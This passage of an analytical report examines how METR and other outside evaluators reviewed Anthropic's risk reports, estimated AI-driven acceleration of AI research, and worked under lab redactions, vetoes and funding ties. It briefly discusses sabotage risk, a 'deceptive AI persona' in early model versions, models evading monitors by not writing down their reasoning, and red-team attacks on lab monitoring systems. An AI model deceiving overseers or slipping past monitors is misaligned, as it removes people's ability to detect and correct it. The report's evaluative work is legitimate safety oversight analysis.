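METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science, though the model had been public for months. The unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, was useful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original risk report alone. It remained unsure whether showing that a model cannot fully automate research is enough to call the risk low.

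Some of the outside evidence did not exist in February. METR could cite months of uneventful public use only because Anthropic had already released the model. The evidence also came late at Maine Yankee, where the company had run the reactor for years before anyone showed that the analysts were right about the missing break sizes. Releasing a model and waiting to see what happens is a poor test if the model might be dangerous. It does not work at all for models that developers use only internally, and AI research would be automated with internal use.

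METR also needed harder tasks for its own tests. These estimate how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated by early 2026.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR doubted the survey partly because of an experiment it had run from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. According to METR's follow-up (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

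AI probably no longer slows programmers down. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

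The programmers' expectations had some value, however. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made those predictions before they knew whether they would be allowed to use AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard. A dashboard that would have taken a long time to build by hand counts as a large speedup, but it may add little value to the project.

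METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Only two had produced work that it could inspect, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that they were closer to the truth because they knew about the 2025 experiment, but accepts that they may have overcorrected.

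If Anthropic's staff exaggerated in the same way, Opus 4.6 was further from replacing a researcher than they thought, and Anthropic's conclusion is safer. But the crucial question in its survey was a forecast about tools that nobody had built yet, and people can easily underestimate those. Someone who had used Opus 4.6 only with the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect another scaffold to more than double its result on the speed-up test. METR was especially sceptical of forecasts about a model's upper limits from people who had spent little time with it. It is well documented that people exaggerate past gains, but only plausible that they underestimate future ones. Since nobody knows the size of either error at Anthropic, an outsider cannot apply a standard correction.

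### What eight times as much code implies

Another approach is to infer the speed-up from what employees produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to estimate what this meant for research. If coding took a share $\beta$ of researchers' time before AI, code output has grown by a factor $M$, and their other work has not changed, their total output grows by a factor of

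$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, so $U = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

Kwa's estimate hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding even more productive to reach the eightfold total. The extra time for other work roughly offsets the lower value of the code. But the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps mainly with less important code.

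This could still be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which a faster researcher does not increase. Using another analyst's rule of thumb, Kwa calculated that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up overall progress by $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8 times. Researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive to double progress. However, nobody outside Anthropic could check its estimate, because it had not published its method.

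The same formula is a rough check on the February survey. In the last quarter of 2025, when Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6, code output was 2.5 times the old level. That implies a gain of about 1.6 times, while the median respondent had reported a doubling. In March 2026 the median gain reported by Anthropic's staff was fourfold, again well above what code output implies. The formula leaves out help with work other than coding, so some of the extra gain that staff reported may be real.

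Lines of code are not a reliable measure of useful work either. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. If AI needs 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and half of the new code is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase becomes 2.7-fold and the formula gives only 1.6. Kwa thinks such a low figure is unlikely and settles on about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by using its own records to measure how much of the new code is useful and how its researchers now divide their time.

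## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's finding on research speed

In the February survey, Anthropic asked employees whether Claude could take over a junior researcher's job. A new version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026. Its threshold for AI research depends on how fast the models are improving, so nobody has to judge whether a model could replace a researcher.

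### The new threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions, and Anthropic meets it when both hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research and development.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that work, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

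In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the updated threshold among the changes to its policy since February, along with an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

There were good reasons to drop the junior-researcher threshold. METR (2026) had objected in May that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A model that did so might have stayed below the threshold. Anthropic had also run out of useful tests for the threshold, but it can measure a rate of improvement again with each new model.

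The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic had already described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone" near the old threshold. As with CB-2, it rewrote a threshold that its models were approaching. But this time the new wording isn't obviously easier to stay under. A company could well double its pace before it could do without junior researchers, and in that case the new threshold is stricter.

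The wording still gives Anthropic a lot of discretion in judging whether the pace has doubled. Cotra's summary includes no figure for how sure Anthropic has to be. There is no agreed unit for "overall capabilities", and the baseline depends on how long progress must last to count as sustained. However, the word "plausibly" means that Anthropic cannot wait for proof that AI is the cause.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

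Anthropic published the 186-page risk report on 14 August. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "low" for the models it had by 15 July, up from "very low" in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from the next day, says there was less conviction behind the rating than before because the best task-based tests had saturated.

Without those tests, much depended on Anthropic's own account of how fast its research was moving. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. The company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

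*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that Anthropic gave METR. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

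METR is right about that. The public and private statements are consistent, because a best estimate just under two can leave a fair chance that the true figure is over two. But the public statement left out this uncertainty, which was what mattered so close to the threshold. Anthropic had done something similar in February, when its risk report said that none of the 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. In its favour, Anthropic showed an outside reviewer the franker version, and it had some reason to round down because it believed the estimate was probably too high.

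The blogger thezvi, who was at first sceptical of risk reports, credited Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing a lot of information, some of it alarming.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

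METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee survey results. Anthropic also shared its forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

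Adding the most recent of the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes that the internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped only once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone looking only at public models could argue that it had.

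METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others by using the day most employees got access to it.

### Measuring speed on a scale without units

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, which can keep rising after models have saturated some of them.

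In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied such choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

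A made-up example shows how the same test results can support such different answers. Suppose that models went from solving tasks rated 100 to tasks rated 110 in one year, and to tasks rated 129 in the next. If a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year. An analyst who spaces the hardest tasks more closely, so that the second year ends at 121, gets 1.1 times from the same results. The engineers who calculated cladding temperatures did not have this problem, because a degree is the same size at 500°F and at 2,000°F.

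When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's trend is probably the better guide. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so comparing later progress with that period makes it look faster.

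Taking all its evidence together, including the index, most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because much of AI research consists of deciding what to try next. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened without that restriction, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

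### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its subjective judgement was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed to research speed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

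If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. As Cotra summarizes the policy, AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. That summary doesn't support the argument that Anthropic is below the threshold because AI didn't produce the whole doubling by itself.

A more serious challenge concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to the power that goes into training the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more computers to test their ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

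$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI triples the effective labour and nothing else changes, software progress becomes $3^{0.55} \approx 1.8$ times as fast. If the company triples its research compute as well, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share is below half.

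This is a good argument about what causes progress, but its implications for the threshold are less clear. The extra computers may explain much of the speed, yet the company might have bought them only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test. Anthropic could defend either counting the speed gained from those computers as AI's contribution or leaving it out. The argument also relies on the company's incentives, so records of how it actually divided its computing power would be better evidence.

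Cotra approached the question from the other end, by asking how much faster researchers must have become if AI has doubled the pace. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let $f$ be the share of past growth that came from better methods, and suppose that methods now improve $s$ times as fast while training compute keeps to its old trend. Overall progress is then faster by a factor of

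$$A = f s + (1 - f).$$

For $A$ to reach 2, $s$ has to be 3 if methods accounted for half of past growth, or 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better methods in turn require both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of $s$, a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra tentatively concludes that labour has to speed up tenfold, as if each researcher could fit ten days of work into one.

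Anthropic's employees reported something close to that. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and its own experiments with programmers give plenty of reason for that caution.

Outside estimates were much lower. Kwa had settled on about 2.5 times for the second quarter of 2026, counting only help with coding. In Cotra's equations, 2.5 times the labour makes methods improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more doubtful still, and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a fourfold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this as AI help worth as much to Anthropic as having every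 technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. Better models came out after the spring, and coding is only part of how AI helps researchers, so the true speed-up in October may have been well above Kwa's figure. If it wasn't, either AI explains less of the acceleration than METR believes, the pace has not doubled, or Cotra's equations require too large a speed-up.

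### Below two or above it

| Estimate of the acceleration | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | – |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's alternative analyses of the index | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |

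A reader who compares the 1.9 with the threshold of 2 will conclude that Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic phrased its public conclusion in August the same way.

US nuclear regulators would have judged the same numbers differently. Their rule for realistic calculations requires a company to show a high probability that the true value is on the safe side of the limit, so they would have looked at the upper end of the range. Here that is 2.8, well above the threshold of 2. If the interval is treated as a slightly skewed probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Regulators would not have let a plant owner rely on a calculation that showed a 40% chance of exceeding the 2,200°F limit.

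If the relative uncertainty stays as large as it was in METR's analysis, the top of the range reaches 2 once the central estimate reaches about 1.4 ($2 \times 1.9 / 2.8 \approx 1.36$). Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, already gave an acceleration of at least 1.5. Under the upper-end rule, Anthropic would then have had to treat the threshold as crossed by September at the latest, on an estimate that a sceptic could fairly call inconclusive. More precise measurements would avoid this, so the upper-end rule gives a company a reason to pay for them, while the other rule doesn't penalise vague ones.

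Someone could also object that METR did not measure quite what the policy describes. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average rate over a whole period. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year over that period, but by 12 a year during its fastest sustained stretch. A current pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest stretch. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR was most confident about well-specified tasks. On the other hand, the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but that has not happened yet, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

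METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by that date. These findings are compatible because the threshold, as METR described it, is an early warning, meant to be reached before models become dangerous. A company can be improving its models twice as fast as before without any of them yet being able to cause a catastrophe.

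The upper-end rule seems better for an early warning, because a warning issued only once the central estimate has passed the threshold will come too late about half the time. Delay also matters more here than in most fields. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was working at double speed, it would have made in that time the progress that used to take more than seven months.

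Cotra went further than the review and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. "Imminently" and "already" are close when the central estimate is 1.9, and the choice between them depends largely on which end of the uncertainty range the writer cares about. The statement carries some weight because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, although the word "may" weakens it slightly.

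Anthropic had reasons to favour both a low estimate and a high one. Crossing its own threshold invites scrutiny and pressure to slow down, but fast progress attracts investors. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also been arguing since September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. A high estimate supports that argument.

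### Outsiders had expected less

People with no stake in the answer had not done better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the 1.9 figure is right, progress sped up by 90%, at least three times the increase Greenblatt had predicted. Cotra wrote that METR's finding, taken at face value, implied faster progress toward superintelligence than most outside researchers had projected, including the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario is known for its short timelines.

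Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below two, was much closer to what METR eventually found. But METR worked largely from Anthropic's data, so an error in the data would have misled both of them. Still, the comparison counts against the simple theory that a developer's estimate is wrong because of the developer's interests and an independent one is right. Greenblatt had no reason to want a low figure, but outsiders had too little information about the models Anthropic was using internally, which showed the change most clearly.

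Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thought others should not have been, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work. But outsiders had seen AI companies' employees overstate their own gains, so it was reasonable to discount what they said, though in this case outsiders apparently discounted it too much.

### What the redactions leave to check

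Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both of METR's documents. In the assessment, it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. METR could still state those conclusions freely. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

The reason is believable, because if a company has found out what makes AI research faster, a detailed account of the evidence would partly be a set of instructions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the details were commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a company would give the same reason if it only wanted to keep its methods from competitors, and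 outside readers can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous to publish.

The redactions remove the most where the argument most needs support. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration were redacted, and Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was too. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even with all the evidence, METR would not have been certain, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

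METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions depend on undisclosed material. Anyone can also compare the public models, because Epoch AI publishes its own version of the index. That comparison omits the internal models, so it cannot show conclusively whether METR's figure is right, but it will become a better test over the next year or so. If Anthropic's public models fall back to the old trend, METR's figure was probably too high.

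Anthropic has begun to release some figures of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last measurement bears directly on Tadepalli's objection. These are still the company's own numbers, but a series published at regular intervals is harder to distort than a single estimate, because a change in method shows up as a break in the trend.

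Some people want legislators to see the hidden material. Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and on 27 November a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Legislators who read the material in confidence could ask METR how it led to the 80% figure, without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. They would need their own technical advisers to judge the answer.

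## Outside evaluators inside the companies, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence in November 2026 that readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's. Whether METR deserves that trust depends partly on who pays for its work, what the reviewers see, who controls publication and who can end the arrangement.

METR lists an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023 as its first. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

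### A review that relied on good faith

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to check the argument.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below a higher threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind the report's argument and asked it to confirm them. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early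 versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic answered in writing and in interviews, but METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. All the non-public evidence came through Anthropic, so METR had to assume that the company's answers were honest and that it had left out nothing important. Written questions give some protection, since an employee who knows an answer is false can expose it later.

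METR was well placed to find weak reasoning. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad tendencies by something like instinct, without writing them down where a monitor could read them. Anthropic had also cited the model's vulnerability to planted instructions as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then fixed many of them, so the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

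Missing facts are much harder to find this way, especially if the company doesn't know them either. By October 2025, for example, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been off for its outside contractors for five months. This was outside the scope of a sabotage review, but if the reviewers had asked about it, Anthropic would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had removed from the report. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. Anthropic had also withheld evidence about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, and it added a short description of that evidence at METR's suggestion.

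### Four companies, then a veto

From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, including its conclusions.

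Around the same time, METR tried a more direct check. According to METR's list of its work, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises didn't rely on the companies' own claims, because the results depended on whether the monitors caught the attacks.

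The 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came with a stricter condition, that Anthropic could veto them. In reviewing the 16-person survey, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and that they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

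Such a statement reassures readers about the review it appears in, but a veto can bias the whole set of published reviews. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews, three of them damning, and blocks two of those. Readers then see eight honest reviews, seven of them favourable. This is the same selection error as publishing only the best of several test scores. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked a METR review, and it let METR publish several significant objections to the survey in May. But outsiders can't confirm that a developer hasn't used its veto unless the reviewer is allowed to disclose when it has.

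### The September commitment and the October terms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should take in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. He committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

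On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

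The accord commits its signatories to work with independent external auditors or evaluators but leaves open who counts as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the accord, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is still a good one, because a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

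Anthropic put its commitment into practice on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment, desks in the offices, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require METR to redact information in predefined categories, and it decides whether an item belongs in one.

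The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes some of the details. The categories of redacted information are supposed to be narrow, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic also said it encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

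| Arrangement | Who pays | What the reviewers see | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's sabotage pilot, October 2025 | METR takes no payment | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions | METR published its review, without Anthropic's checklist answers | Anthropic, since it took part voluntarily |
| METR's four-company exercise, February to March 2026 | METR takes no payment | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | METR, but each company approves the release of its own evidence | Each company |
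| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, May and 20 October 2026 | METR takes no payment | Unredacted report; in May also survey material and answers to questions | Anthropic can veto or redact | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Newest models and their safeguards | No common standard for what evaluators must report | Anthropic, which controls the funding |
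| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | METR takes no payment, but uses Anthropic's models free | Internal tools, about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic, which can withdraw access |

METR set out conditions on 14 October under which it keeps the right to disclose whether a company has used its power to redact, and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations that developers could let it carry out. One would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour. Another would examine whether the developer's internal AI agents could get away with serious harm. The third would assess how much AI is speeding up a company's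 research, and METR published an assessment of this kind about Anthropic three weeks later.

METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" in the post on that assessment, whereas the terms Anthropic had announced allowed redactions only in a few narrow categories. The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. But if the November redactions were made under the announced terms, those categories are broader in practice than Anthropic described.

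Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but sixteen days later it removed more than half of the most informative evidence from one it could not veto. The reviewers' different levels of access probably explain most of this. Jurkovic and colleagues had read one internal report, while METR's other team had spent eleven weeks with access to unreleased models and training compute figures, so it knew far more that Anthropic wanted to keep from rivals. Better access makes a reviewer's verdict more reliable but tends to leave others less able to check it.

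### Accenture as evaluator, supplier and customer

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluators' work directly. When it announced the arrangement, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither existed yet.

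Accenture also has a large business that depends on Anthropic's products. It is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

Customers want to know whether a product is safe, and Accenture is big enough to make demands that a small charity can't and to survive losing the evaluation contract. The joint business group is the more serious conflict, because Accenture earns money when its clients adopt Claude. If its evaluators found a severe fault in a new Claude model, they would be damaging a product that their colleagues were selling.

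Under criteria Anthropic published four weeks after the Accenture announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how an evaluator meets these criteria if Anthropic pays its fees and its programmers use Claude Code on a larger scale than anyone else's. Anthropic did openly acknowledge the funding problem.

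A pooled fund would fix part of this. If six developers each paid $200 million a year into a fund controlled by an independent board, the board could assign evaluators to companies, and no developer could punish a critical evaluator by cutting its fee. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole for funding, and Accenture would still have a commercial interest in Claude, which it sells.

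### OpenAI's agreements and its dismissal of three researchers

In November 2026, OpenAI made its own agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Using several evaluators helps because a company that has a dispute with one still has to deal with the others. Readers can also compare the groups' findings if at least two of them study the same question.

A month earlier OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns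 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company invited. The public record doesn't establish what information was at issue, whether the researchers had permission to share it, or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct from others. It also doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted to hide anything in particular from METR. The dismissals did not end OpenAI's relationship with METR, which published its findings about weaknesses in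 OpenAI's monitoring thirteen days after the announcement and was included in the November agreements.

The dismissals may still have made METR's work harder. Outside reviewers learn much from employees, who know which questions to ask and which documents to request. At Maine Yankee, the NRC reviewed the accident code for six years and approved it, then learned about the missing calculations from an anonymous letter. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews. If employees at a developer believe that a badly judged conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, some will say less, even if the dismissals were entirely justified. The evaluator can't measure this effect because it doesn't know what employees would otherwise have said.

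A clear written rule about what staff may tell reviewers would protect both employees and companies. Employees could check it before speaking, and a company that later dismissed someone could point to the clause they had broken. Anthropic's advice to treat METR's team like colleagues is a start, but it would not settle a dispute over a specific document.

### Is METR independent enough?

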